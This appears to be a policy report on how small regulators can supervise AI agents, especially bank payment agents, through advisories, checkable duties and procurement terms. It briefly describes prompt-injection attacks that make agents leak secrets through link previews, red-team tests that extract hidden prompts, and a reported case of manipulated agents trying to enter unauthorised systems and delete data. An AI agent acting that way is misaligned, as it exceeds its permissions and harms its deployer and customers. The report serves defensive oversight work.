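ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, issued a warning quickly by relaying one from its Chinese counterpart, CNCERT. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) explains an attack in which a malicious page makes the agent write a web address containing the user's secrets. When a chat app previews the link, it automatically sends the secrets to the attacker. The notice appeared ten weeks before Singapore's advisory, but the only source it lists is an article on The Hacker News, a security news site, so any error in the article would have become an error in an official Thai notice. Staff could have read CNCERT's original with a translation tool, which might have taken an extra hour.

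ThaiCERT's notice also shows how quickly borrowed advice can need revision. It recommended running OpenClaw in an isolated container, a sealed-off compartment on a computer. Two months later, Singapore's IMDA warned that basic containers may not be enough, because they share parts of the underlying system and software can escape from them. ThaiCERT also advised users to disable automatic updates for extensions, while IMDA advised them to update OpenClaw itself promptly. The two recommendations are compatible, but a hurried reader could easily turn off the wrong updates.

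The central bank's warning is the hardest to verify. EconoTimes' *CBN Officials Urge Nigerian Banks to Limit AI-Agent Access* (2026) takes the remarks from the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay and notes that they have not been confirmed against a transcript or recording. According to that account, Rakiya Yusuf, who heads payments supervision, said AI should never have "more access, authority, or autonomy than the implementing institutions can safely manage". THISDAY's *CBN, Stakeholders Harp on Collaboration to Drive Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) covers what appears to be the same conference and quotes the central bank's chief risk officer, Blaise Ijebor, but not Yusuf. Unless the central bank publishes the text, banks that want to follow the advice can rely only on a newspaper's wording.

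The officials also discussed different problems. Yusuf's remark was about agents that banks use themselves, while Ijebor spoke mainly about criminals who use AI. Komolafe (2026), in *Cyber Threats*, reports that Ijebor cited an Anthropic investigation into an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. EconoTimes points out that Anthropic's account did not identify any Nigerian bank among the targets. Ijebor's advice, such as not letting urgency override authentication, is sound against a cloned voice on the telephone, but it does little about a refund agent whose login gives it access to too many accounts.

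The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), is by far the most specific. It gives individuals and organisations separate lists of advice. Individuals should keep passwords and financial records out of the agent's reach, and organisations should test their controls by attempting forbidden actions. The advice about the action log is so precise because OpenClaw saves its log by default in a folder that the computer clears at every restart, so an organisation that never changed this setting could lose the record of an incident by rebooting.

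Advice this precise took time and required other people's experience. IMDA drew on government technologists and on firms including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent that had experimented with OpenClaw. By late April 2026 a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities in the software, more than ten of them critical. Precise advice also goes out of date quickly, and CSA already had to mention newer variants such as NanoClaw, whose default settings may differ. A small regulator could relay a short, dated warning within days, citing the original, and replace it once a better-staffed agency has published detailed advice.

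### Singapore's framework for agents

For advice that outlasts a single product, a regulator can borrow from a broader text, most obviously IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is for organisations that build agents or buy them from others, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. Its advice is grouped into what IMDA calls four dimensions, which the bank's refund agent can illustrate.

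**Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The bank first asks how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. The damage depends partly on whether the agent can change records and whether anyone can undo its actions. The likelihood rises with the complexity of the task, the agent's freedom to plan and the agent's contact with outside data. The bank then gives the agent only the tools it needs. IMDA prefers fixed controls to written instructions, which the model may fail to follow, so the payment system itself should reject a refund above $50.

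**Make humans meaningfully accountable.** The bank decides who answers for the agent, both inside the bank and among its suppliers. It requires an employee's approval for irreversible or unusual actions. To check that employees read the agent's proposals, IMDA recommends tracking how long they take and how often they reject or change one. If no approver is available, the system should block the action.

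**Implement technical controls and processes.** The bank tests the agent repeatedly before launch, checking the steps it takes as well as its final answer. It then releases the agent gradually, perhaps to experienced staff first, and monitors it. The bank should review it again whenever the agent gets a new model or tool.

To enable end-user responsibility, businesses should tell customers at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees need training and enough practice to handle refunds themselves when the agent is unavailable.

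IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on the January original. It kept the four dimensions but now treats agents supplied by third parties as a risk factor, because the deployer sees and controls less of what they do. It also adds risks from several agents working together, advice on managing changes, and measures of approval rates and response times. These measures may be the most useful addition for a small regulator, since an inspector can calculate both from timestamps and approval records.

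The update also has many new case studies, which show that the advice is workable, but they are the companies' own accounts, and a company has little reason to submit a failure. The companies' judgements also need checking. Dayos, an automation firm, classes 60% of its IT requests as minor and fully reversible and lets an agent handle them, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. These include requests for access. Dayos can withdraw access later, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential file that someone has already read. A regulator that borrows the idea of tiers should decide for itself what counts as reversible.

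### Which parts to copy

Singapore wrote its framework for a country with plenty of engineers. A savings cooperative with one IT employee can follow some of it easily but would not know how to start on the rest. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Recommendation | Skill the deployer needs | Use for a small regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval before payments, deletions and messages to outsiders | Little | Copy unchanged |
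| Tell users that they are dealing with an agent and name a human contact | Little | Copy unchanged |
| Divide responsibilities with suppliers in the contract | A lawyer | Copy unchanged |
| Block forbidden tools through access controls | Ordinary IT staff | Copy unchanged |
| Track rejected proposals and review times | Some data skills | Add a standard reporting form |
| Review changes before they take effect | IT staff who receive update notices | List the changes that count |
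| Give each agent a cryptographically verifiable identity | Specialists | Ask for a separate login and a central register |
| Model possible attacks and trace untrusted data through the system | Security specialists | Recommend to large deployers |
| Detect abnormal behaviour automatically | Data scientists | Recommend to large deployers |
| Test whole workflows repeatedly | AI testers | Start with simple access tests |

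Ordinary staff can do some of the testing. The consultancy Knovel tested an agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, to see whether users could get information they weren't allowed to see. The testers used seven accounts across four business areas. For example, they logged in as a user limited to property data and asked indirectly about a hotel's revenue. A bank's employees could run the same kind of test with customer records. Knovel's testers also gave the agent partly correct fragments of its hidden instructions to see whether it would complete them, which requires someone who knows how such attacks work.

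A deployer that cannot manage the harder parts should run a less powerful agent. IMDA similarly advises that if a third-party product lacks the necessary security features, the deployer can narrow the agent's task or keep sensitive data away from it. Bank of Singapore's agents read tax filings and property documents and draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth, but employees check the memo and make the decision. A small bank that could not test an agent properly could follow this model and use one that only reads and drafts, although even that agent could leak what it reads.

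Financial regulators could also draw on the AI risk toolkit that Singapore's monetary authority and 24 industry partners produced in March 2026. Data protection offices can look to their French, Spanish and British counterparts, which have all published on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. South-East Asian agencies may also be able to adapt Singapore's text together, since Singapore leads the regional working group on AI governance. Agencies that borrow guidance should record which version they used, because it may soon be revised. IMDA, for example, updated its framework again on 5 June, 16 days after publishing version 1.5.

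### Making a recommendation checkable

IMDA mostly tells organisations what they "should consider", which suits voluntary guidance but leaves an inspector with nothing to check. Yusuf's reported advice has the same weakness. Every bank believes that it can safely manage the access it has granted, and no document would prove otherwise until something went wrong. A version for payments might read:

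> Before an agent can make payments, the bank should set limits in its payment system on the size of each payment, the total per day and the accounts the agent can pay from. The agent's login should not be able to change these limits. An employee should approve any payment that exceeds them. Each quarter, staff should tell the agent to make a payment above the limit, and they should record the result. The bank should name a manager responsible for the agent and keep the records for two years.

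This is still a recommendation because it uses "should" throughout, but a central bank with the power to demand documents can now find out which banks followed it. Suppose a bank's agent made 40,000 payments last month under a limit of ₦50,000 per payment. The inspector sorts the action log by amount, finds 312 payments above the limit and matches 309 of them to approval records. The bank has to explain the other three. The daily total matters because, without it, an agent could split one large payment into many small ones.

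A bank could satisfy this wording by setting a very high limit, so the regulator should also ask how the bank chose the figure and compare it with those of similar banks. The new wording is also narrower than Yusuf's principle, which covers customer data, account freezes and anything else an agent might touch. Each of these would need its own wording. For decisions about customers, Financial Nigeria's *Nigeria’s digital finance push needs a human override ledger* similarly suggests that the institution record the outcome in plain language, the data behind it, and the person with authority to change it. An inspector could pick 20 frozen accounts and ask for all three items for each.

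### Warnings in place of enforcement

An understaffed agency may come to rely on advisories instead of enforcement. A warning makes the news and upsets nobody, whereas an inspection takes weeks and may end in court. Careful firms spend money following the advice while careless ones ignore it, so an advisory can put the careful firms at a competitive disadvantage. Repeated warnings make this worse. Ujah (2026) reports in *Nigeria* that Yusuf had already urged banks and fintechs in September 2026 to treat cybersecurity and technology suppliers as matters of financial stability. If every conference brings another warning with no deadline or consequence, banks will reasonably conclude that they can wait.

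A warning can be the first stage of enforcement. It gives firms time to fix a problem and makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later. Nigeria's central bank already works this way on fraud. Arise News' *CBN Directs Banks to Cut Fraud Losses, Enforce 30-Minute Response Rule Nationwide* reports that the regulator gave banks 30 minutes to respond to fraud, and that Yusuf said inspections would begin soon. Inspectors can use timestamps to check whether banks met the limit. The reported remarks on agents came with nothing comparable.

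Other authorities have moved quickly from warnings to firmer measures. In China, a standards committee published draft security guidelines for OpenClaw-type agents on 31 March 2026, about two weeks after ThaiCERT relayed CNCERT's warning. In November 2026, Ghana's central bank warned that attackers' AI agents had disrupted banking apps and the text menus that people use to bank on basic phones, and its governor also directed banks to install fraud-monitoring tools, according to The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services* (2026). It is easier to give orders after attacks have happened, as they had in Ghana, but for banks' own agents, a regulator would ideally act before the first large loss.

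The objection therefore seems right about advisories that nobody follows up, but much weaker against those with a deadline and a planned inspection. So far, nobody has followed up on the four warnings above.

There is also no evidence that firms complied with the advisories. CSA gives no figures on how many organisations changed their OpenClaw settings, and the accounts of the two Nigerian warnings include no compliance figures either. ThaiCERT's page had 392 views, but views don't measure how many readers changed their settings. Nigeria does have good figures on fraud. Losses from digital payment fraud fell from ₦52.26 billion in 2024 to ₦25.85 billion in 2025, which the central bank attributes to better monitoring, linked identity databases and tighter controls. That fall came before the November remarks, so it cannot be evidence that they worked.

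A regulator could gather some evidence of its own with little staff time. Suppose it supervises 40 institutions that use agents. Before publishing an advisory, it asks each one whether the payment system limits what the agent can spend and when staff last tested that limit. Three months after publication, it asks again and requests the test record. If each second reply takes two hours to read, reading them all takes 80 hours, less than half the time for one full review in the invented budget above. If the number of institutions with a tested limit rises from 12 to 25, the advisory probably helped, although a widely reported theft in the same months could have had the same effect. To separate the two, the regulator could send a detailed letter to 20 institutions chosen at random and delay the other 20 letters until after the second round of questions. Institutions that don't reply, or that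 claim a limit but cannot produce a test record, are good candidates for the first inspections.

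## Setting duties on deployers that are cheap to check

A bank can ignore an advisory without breaking the law. If that happens, the regulator will want to impose a duty instead, and it should choose one that its own staff can check. The best duties for a small regulator are those where a record shows whether they were breached, because duties that require someone to judge a model are much harder to enforce.

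A rule that forbids a bank's payment agent to pay more than ₦50,000 without an employee's approval is easier to check than one that requires the agent to be "safe and reliable". The regulator can prove a breach of the payment limit with a single record of a larger payment that has no approval attached. To prove that the agent is not safe and reliable, the regulator needs a specialist who can test it, and the bank will hire another specialist to dispute the results.

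An official drafting a duty can test it by asking which document would reveal a breach, and whether an inspector who knows nothing about AI models could understand that document. Keeping the record should be a separate duty, because otherwise a bank could benefit from losing its logs. It also helps if someone outside the firm holds part of the evidence, since a firm that breaks a rule may also alter its records.

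### Six duties compared

The ratings and times below are rough estimates for one agent at one bank.

| Duty | What the inspector does | Time | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | Reads the settings and sorts the payments | 2 to 3 hours | Low, unless the bank sets a very high limit or runs several agents |
| Action log | Picks payments from the ledger and looks for them in the log | Half a day | Medium: staff can omit or edit entries |
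| Named responsible person | Reads the appointment letter and interviews the person | 1 hour | High: the bank can name someone with no power |
| Human approval | Compares approval times and refusal rates | Half a day | High: staff can approve everything unread |
| Tested stop procedure | Watches a drill | Half a day on site | Medium: the bank can rehearse on a test copy |
| Outside assurance | Reads the auditor's report and terms | A day, plus a specialist | High: the bank can pick a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |

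Permission limits work best because the payment system enforces them even when nobody is watching. Human approval can easily become a formality. An employee who has to approve 900 proposals in an eight-hour day has 32 seconds for each. The FSB's June 2026 draft of its sound practices advises financial institutions to investigate cases where staff approve an agent's recommendations without ever changing one, which it calls "rubber-stamping". A regulator could go further and limit how many proposals one person may approve in a day, which an inspector could check by counting approvals.

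Naming a responsible person gives the regulator someone to call, though it doesn't directly prevent harm. The African Mirror reports that in many South African financial firms no single executive is accountable for AI. An inspector can check whether the named person has real power by asking them to stop the agent during the visit. This drill tests both the duty to name someone and the duty to be able to stop the agent. It should use the live system at a quiet hour, and the inspector should note when the manager gave the order and when the last payment left the bank. If staff stop the agent at 10:00 but the payment system keeps processing queued orders until 10:20, the procedure has a gap that a policy document would not have revealed.

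Outside assurance is the only one of the six that can cover how the model behaves, such as how often it follows instructions hidden in an invoice. But the regulator needs someone who can tell a good audit from a bad one. Outside assurance makes sense mainly for the largest deployers, or where several banks buy the same agent and can split the cost. The FSB's draft mentions such pooled audits.

### A payment agent with a daily cap

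Imagine a Nigerian bank whose agent pays refunds and small invoices. The payment system rejects any payment above ₦50,000 and halts the agent after 200 payments in a day. The most it can move before it halts is therefore

200 × ₦50,000 = ₦10 million.

This worst-case figure holds whether the cause is a bad plan, a hidden instruction or a faulty model update, so the supervisor can know it without knowing how likely each cause is. The only technical condition is that the agent cannot use its login to change the limits.

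If the cap's count resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong at 23:50 can make 200 payments before midnight and 200 just after, and move ₦20 million in twenty minutes. Over a three-day weekend with nobody watching, the loss could reach ₦30 million. It is better to keep the agent stopped after its 200th payment until the responsible manager restarts it. A thief who knows the limit could still stop at 199 payments each day, so someone also has to check the payments daily. The cap should cover all the bank's payment agents together, because five agents with separate caps could move ₦50 million.

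The level of the limit needs checking too. Suppose the agent makes 90 payments on an ordinary day, averaging ₦20,000, for a total of ₦1.8 million. The ₦10 million maximum is more than five times what it needs. A separate ceiling of ₦4 million on the day's total would cut the worst case by 60% and still leave room for a day twice as busy as usual. Tight limits can delay payments, however. If the agent has 260 payments to make before a public holiday, 60 of them will have to wait for an employee, who will need two hours to handle them at two minutes each.

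To verify this, the inspector asks for the action log and the bank's ledger of payments made with the agent's login, both covering the same month. Sorting the ledger by amount shows whether any payment exceeded ₦50,000, and counting payments by date shows the busiest day. If that day has 214 payments, which is over the daily cap, either the cap failed or someone raised it, and the bank must produce the record of the change. The inspector then matches the two files by reference number. If the ledger has 2,714 payments and the log only 2,707, seven are missing from the log. A software fault or deletion may explain the gap, but either way the bank has breached its duty to keep a complete log. These checks take an afternoon with a spreadsheet. A bank could alter both files, so the inspector should also compare a few dozen payments with records held by the recipients' banks.

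For the bank, ₦10 million may be a minor loss. For 200 customers who each lose ₦50,000, it may be weeks of wages. The cap also does nothing about several other harms:

| Harm | Why the cap does not help | A duty that might |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks customer records | No money moves | A daily limit on the records it can open |
| The agent fails to pay people | The cap restricts only payments made | A daily list of payments more than 48 hours late |
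| The agent changes a supplier's account number and another system pays | The agent makes no payment | Employee approval of changed account details |
| The agent wrongly refuses refunds | No money moves | Refusal counts and a person who can reverse a refusal |
| A faulty model update reaches 30 banks | Each bank stays within its cap, but together they can lose ₦300 million a day | A register of models and versions, and staggered updates |

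DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer discovered, only because it tested for it, that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files. No payment cap would have stopped this, though limits on access could contain such an agent.

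A more general worry is that firms will put their effort into whatever inspectors count, and unfair treatment is hard to count. An inspector can see from refusal rates that an agent rejects more refund claims from one region, but a statistician is needed to judge whether there is a good reason for the difference. Checkable duties are still the right place to start, because they free the few specialists for questions like that one.

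### Existing powers that can carry these duties

Regulators can impose most of these duties without an AI law. An agent has a login, as an employee does, so a supervisor can reasonably apply its existing rules on access and cyber security. *Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus* (Malinga, 2026) reports that South Africa's Prudential Authority introduced standards on cyber resilience, cloud computing and data offshoring over the past year. South African firms that offer automated financial advice must already meet standards on human oversight, internal controls and the testing of their algorithms. The law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may in time use the FSB's voluntary practices to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations. A small regulator could tell banks which of these practices it considers part of their existing security duties.

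Section 37 of the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by another law. When an exception applies, the firm must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

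A bank will often be able to rely on the contract exception, so the safeguards are more useful to an inspector. The bank should be able to show how many customers contested an agent's decision, how long each waited and how many won. If 60 people contested and none succeeded, the inspector can read a sample of the files. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a bank may add a clerk who clicks "approve" and argue that a human made the decision. The inspector can challenge that argument by checking how often the clerk refuses and how quickly the clerk decides. Section 37 would not support a payment cap, because a cap does not concern decisions about individuals. Nigeria would need to impose one through the central bank's powers over the banks it licenses.

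### Kenya's draft guidance note

Kenya has gone furthest in spelling out what an existing privacy law requires of AI. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's draft *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) applies the country's Data Protection Act to each stage of a system's life, from design to disposal. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, describes the 36-page draft in detail.

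The draft relies heavily on the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of how a system could harm the people whose data it uses and how the firm will prevent that harm. It lists 12 example uses and requires an assessment for eight of them, including credit scoring, recruitment screening and fraud detection in payment systems. Three more need one unless the firm documents that the risk is low. These include a chatbot designed to take in no personal data, which is on the list because users may type some in anyway. Only predictive maintenance of industrial machines that uses no personal data is exempt.

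For significant decisions about credit, insurance, jobs, housing, health, education or public services, a firm must meaningfully involve a human, tell people that a machine made the decision and explain the logic on request. Anyone who contests the result must be able to reach a person with the authority to reverse it, and the firm must test this review mechanism before launch. Once the system is running, the firm must keep a register of incidents and remedies and document every retraining or change of provider. If it replaces the system, it must repeat the whole process, starting with a new assessment.

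Some of these requirements pass the test of checkable duties much better than others:

| Requirement in the draft | Evidence | Can an ordinary inspector check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before launch | The signed assessment | Its existence, yes; its quality, only partly |
| Human review that can reverse a decision | Test records and reversal figures | Yes |
| Register of incidents and remedies | The register | Yes |
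| Written agreement with outside data processors | The contract | Yes |
| Accuracy and fairness tests across demographic groups | Test data and results | No |
| Removal of personal data from a trained model | A technical report | No |

The last requirement applies where someone could recover personal data from a model that a firm is retiring. Few Kenyan banks could comply on their own, and the regulator could not easily tell whether they had complied. The draft would be easier to enforce if the office announced that it would inspect the middle three rows first.

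The draft regulates personal data and decisions about people. Its larger gap for agents is that none of the obligations PPC Land describes limits what a system may spend or change, so an agent that pays the wrong supplier might comply with all of them.

Mwanaspoti's *Regulator now plans tighter data shields on offshore AI platforms* presents the draft as a way to hold foreign AI providers accountable for breaches abroad. That will be difficult. In allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026), the outgoing commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, says limited technical capacity and dependence on foreign platforms weaken Kenya's position with global technology firms. The commissioner's office has much more power over the Kenyan bank or insurer that signs the contract.

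The draft note has no commencement date, and its future depends partly on people who did not write it. *Kenya Nominates New Data Privacy Chief* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that President Ruto nominated Lydia Chelagat to replace Kassait in November, subject to Parliament's approval. The draft also contradicts itself in places. For example, under the Act a firm "may" appoint a data protection officer, but the draft's table of high-risk uses treats the officer's involvement as a minimum obligation. Guidance cannot turn an option in a statute into a duty, so a firm could challenge that part in court.

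Kenya may create a second regulator. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would set up an independent AI commissioner and add duties for high-risk systems. A new office could bring a budget and clearer powers, but it would also compete with the data protection office for the same few specialists.

### Peru's statute and Brazil's order

Peru passed a dedicated AI law, Law 31814, in July 2023. The law promotes the use of AI and sets out principles, but leaves the detailed duties to a regulation, which the government issued 26 months later, in September 2025, as Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM. The decree bans some uses, classes others as high-risk, and requires transparency and human oversight for those. It phases in the duties by sector over several years, which gives many firms more time to comply. Inspectors will need something visible to check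 for human oversight, such as the name of the person who can stop the system and a record of the times they did.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted under a general privacy law instead. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy that allowed it to train AI models on Brazilian users' personal data, or be fined R$50,000 a day. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to a plan that included telling users about the training and making it easier to object. The case concerned training data, not an agent, but the same method would work for agents too. The ANPD could find the problem in a published policy and check the remedy by looking at notices and an objection form, without examining the model. Meta could hardly abandon the Brazilian market, however, which gave the ANPD an advantage that Cambodia's regulators, for instance,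 do not have.

Article 20 of the same Brazilian law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. It does not require a human to do the review, so a bank could in principle have one system check another. A regulator copying the article should require human review.

### Blocking a service

When a foreign provider does not cooperate, a government can block its service. Indonesia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later, after users had been getting it to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. Grok was not acting as an agent in these cases, because it produced images on request and users decided what to do with them.

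Regulators needed no expertise in AI models to impose the blocks, because the images were enough evidence. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after X, the social network that offers Grok, promised further safeguards. It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed, because regulators in larger markets were pressing the company over the same images in the same weeks, and it might have changed course anyway. Determined users could also get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

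Blocking works less well for agents. A consumer website is easy to identify, but a bank's agent may reach its model through a cloud service in a third country that hundreds of other firms use for other things. Blocking the chatbot's website might not cut that connection. If the central bank blocked the cloud service instead, it could stop refunds, fraud checks and customer messages at once at every bank that depends on the service, which is the kind of outage the central bank is supposed to prevent.

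Ordering the deployer to act is usually better than blocking. The regulator can tell one bank to withdraw the agent's payment rights while staff take over the work, and it can check the ledger to see whether the bank obeyed. Such an order is realistic if the bank has tested its procedure for stopping the agent. Blocking remains useful when a provider serves the public directly and has no local deployer, as with Grok.

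### Legislating early or waiting

The AI policy that Bangladesh published in early 2026 would create seven regulators and an oversight committee that could decide cases somewhat as a court does. It would also require impact assessments for high-risk systems. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former Bangladeshi civil servants, argue that the state cannot deliver this. They expect the proposed data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from another department, most with no background in machine learning. Major government databases cannot yet exchange data. Under these conditions, they write, the policy leads citizens to believe they are protected when they are not.

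Their title overstates the evidence a little. Bangladesh's document is a policy, and their examples from Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia are also policies or strategies, so none of them shows a law failing in use. They report that Rwanda had raised $1.2 million of the $76.5 million its policy needs, but this figure dates from 2023, the year the government approved the policy. The missing institutions are stronger evidence. As of April 2026, neither Ghana nor Rwanda had opened its promised Responsible AI Office, and Indonesia had not set up the ethics council in its 2020 strategy. Even in the EU, only eight of 27 member states had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline.

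There is still a good case for legislating early. Some regulators need a law before they can demand an action log. Regulators also tend to get money and staff after the law gives them a mandate, and it is much cheaper for firms to build logging into an agent before launch than afterwards. Chowdhury and Das do not recommend waiting either. They want one well-funded regulator with real authority, trained officials and a focus on two or three sectors. In Bangladesh, mobile payments would be a sensible first sector for overseeing agents, since they already have limits and ledgers.

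In September 2026, South Africa's financial regulators were waiting for the FSB's final report so that they could use its principles in a joint discussion paper, according to Whitehead (2026) in *FSCA Holds Off on AI Rules Until Global Standards Body Reports*. The FSB published the report on 15 October, and the South African Reserve Bank, the FSCA and the Prudential Authority issued their paper by early December. In it, they ask whether to sort AI systems into high, medium and low risk, what accountability structures firms need, and how firms should manage risks from models and outside suppliers (Mawson, 2026, *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules*). The paper sets no requirements or supervisory expectations, and comments are open until late February 2027.

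South Africa gained some useful material by waiting. The FSB's June draft already contained fairly concrete advice on agents. It suggested that firms give each agent its own identifier, list forbidden actions and require human or dual approval for transactions above a set value. It also suggested not giving agents direct access to payment systems, and recording which tools they use so that staff notice when an agent opens more customer records than its task requires. DIGIT reports that the final version added material on agents, documentation and suppliers. A small regulator could not easily have gathered this experience itself. Common rules also mean that banks operating in several countries don't have to build a different log for each.

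Rules on agents were also less urgent because South African finance mostly used older AI, as the FSCA had pointed out. Rules written too early may fit the wrong technology. AI rules drafted around chatbots in 2023, for example, would probably have left out payment limits.

But 28 months will have passed between the start of the regulators' survey in October 2024 and the close of comments. The African Mirror reported that a formal framework was not expected before early 2027, and with comments still arriving in February, it will probably come later. Mawson reports that in the 2024 survey, fewer than three in ten of the firms using AI had board-level oversight and processes to validate their models. Firms may have improved since, but the regulators will not know without another survey.

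The FSB also did not set the minimum baseline that South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority had asked for. In its *Response to Consultation*, the regulator warned that where supervisors are stretched, a flexible framework "can effectively become voluntary in practice", because firms pick the easiest parts. It wanted a baseline that no firm could avoid by citing its size, even if this was only "a short list of non-negotiables". The FSB's final practices remain voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and complexity.

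South Africa could write that list itself. It might require agents that move customers' money to have a daily cap, a complete log, a manager who can stop the agent and a person who can reverse its decisions. A small insurer could meet these requirements by running a simpler agent or by leaving payments to employees. The discussion paper's harder questions, such as how to validate a model or where to draw the line between medium and high risk, are worth months of consultation, but a payment cap is not. The Prudential Authority could start by asking each bank what its current limit is.

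## Using procurement rules when government buys agents

A government office that buys an agent can put a payment cap in the contract without waiting for a consultation or a new law. The supplier is usually a software firm that builds the agent on another company's model, and the office can refuse to buy if the supplier won't disclose which model it uses. A regulator would need a legal power to demand the same information from a private firm.

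Contracts are also easier to enforce than vague statutory duties such as "appropriate" security. If a contract requires 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the model, the office needs only the dates of the notice and the change to prove a breach. It can then withhold a payment, and the supplier has to decide whether the money is worth a lawsuit.

Procurement rules don't apply to private banks and employers, so they still need duties of their own. A small regulator rarely buys agents itself, but it can help write the contract terms that other public offices use.

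### Chile's standard terms

Chile made such terms compulsory for about a year. ChileCompra, the national purchasing agency, issued standard tender terms for data science and AI projects in December 2022. It had developed them with GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* (2025) describes two pilot purchases that informed the terms, one of a fraud-detection model for the National Health Fund and one of a tool to measure the quality of the Public Defender's outsourced legal services. The OECD's catalogue entry on the terms, *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*, lists user profiling, fraud detection and predictive models as examples of what they covered. These are older kinds of system that give an official a score or forecast to use, rather than agents that take actions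 themselves.

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) provides the best evidence of how the terms worked, in a case study of SUSESO, Chile's social security and medical insurance supervisor. About 80 staff process some 200,000 claims a year. In 2023 SUSESO ran two tenders under the terms, one for a model to speed up medical-leave claims and one for an audit of a model it already used on mental health claims. The terms required suppliers to analyse and document risks, including bias in the training data and the model.

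Moya, the official in charge of both projects, told Kaye that the terms had pushed suppliers to take these requirements seriously and had given him a reason to spend time on them despite his deadlines. But he found the terms rigid. He thought they gave too much weight to price and too little to a supplier's experience with data protection and bias, and that they did not explain how to divide decisions between staff and a model.

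This account comes mostly from one official, and the medical-leave model was not yet in use when Kaye published, so nobody could say whether claimants were better off. ChileCompra had already revoked the terms in December 2023, along with other templates, to adapt them to a new procurement law. Universidad de los Andes' register entry, *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*, lists them as mandatory but no longer in force.

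Recommendations have replaced them. The latest version, dated 12 March 2026, proposes contract clauses on algorithmic audits, data protection assessments and security. The OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) describes it as non-binding and lists expected benefits but no results so far.

Most of the Chilean public bodies in a recent review had not followed voluntary advice on a related subject, algorithmic transparency. The Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) identified nine public bodies that said they used automated decision systems. Six of them had not set up the algorithmic transparency section that the council recommends. Nine is a small number, and the advice concerned disclosure rather than purchasing, but a busy office may well leave out optional contract clauses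 too.

### Rules in Colombia, India and Kenya

Colombia has gone further than Chile's current advice. *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the national purchasing agency, describes Joint Directive 007 of 2025, which two oversight bodies issued after a Constitutional Court ruling. Article 23 requires public bodies to include clauses on algorithmic transparency and good development practice in every contract that involves an algorithmic system. The directive defines AI to include systems whose decisions can influence "real or virtual environments", which is broad enough to cover agents.

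Systems that allocate benefits count as high-risk, so a Colombian office using an agent for this would have to publish the agent's decision criteria, an impact analysis and a way to object. The requirements that Bonilla Prieto and colleagues list do not cover what a system may spend or change, or what its log should record.

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, recommends in its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM* (2025) that every AI system supplied to government come with an "AI bill of materials", a list of its components. The list has 19 items, including the model's name, version and developer, the sources of its training data, the software it depends on and its known vulnerabilities. An office can use it to check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects its systems.

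The bill of materials in CERT-In's guidelines describes a model well but is a poor fit for an agent, because it has no entry for the tools an agent can use, the records it can change or its action log. The guidelines often use the word "must", but *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (AZB & Partners, 2025) treats them as voluntary. A buyer can make the list binding by requiring it in the contract. The G7 (2026) has since published its own minimum elements for such lists, which a small buyer can also borrow from.

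Kenya's draft guidance note on AI affects purchasing only indirectly. To keep the required record of retraining and changes of provider, a Kenyan benefits office would need its supplier to report them, so it would have to require those reports in the contract.

| Instrument | Status | Does it cover agents? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's standard terms, 2022 | Mandatory for a year, then revoked | Aimed at models that score or predict | How staff and system share decisions |
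| Chile's Directive 44/2026 | Voluntary | Covers automated decisions; the OECD's summary does not mention agents | No binding force |
| Colombia's Joint Directive 007, 2025 | Binding | Yes, through a broad definition | Permission limits and action logs |
| India's component list, 2025 | Voluntary | Only the model inside the agent | Tools, permissions and action logs |
| Kenya's draft note, 2026 | Draft | Where the agent uses personal data | Limits on what it may spend or change |

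A buyer of agents therefore has to add some clauses of its own.

### From need to trial

Suppose a benefits office decides 2,000 sickness claims a month and wants an agent to read each form, check employment records and pay the simple claims. A caseworker there decides about ten claims a day, roughly the pace at SUSESO.

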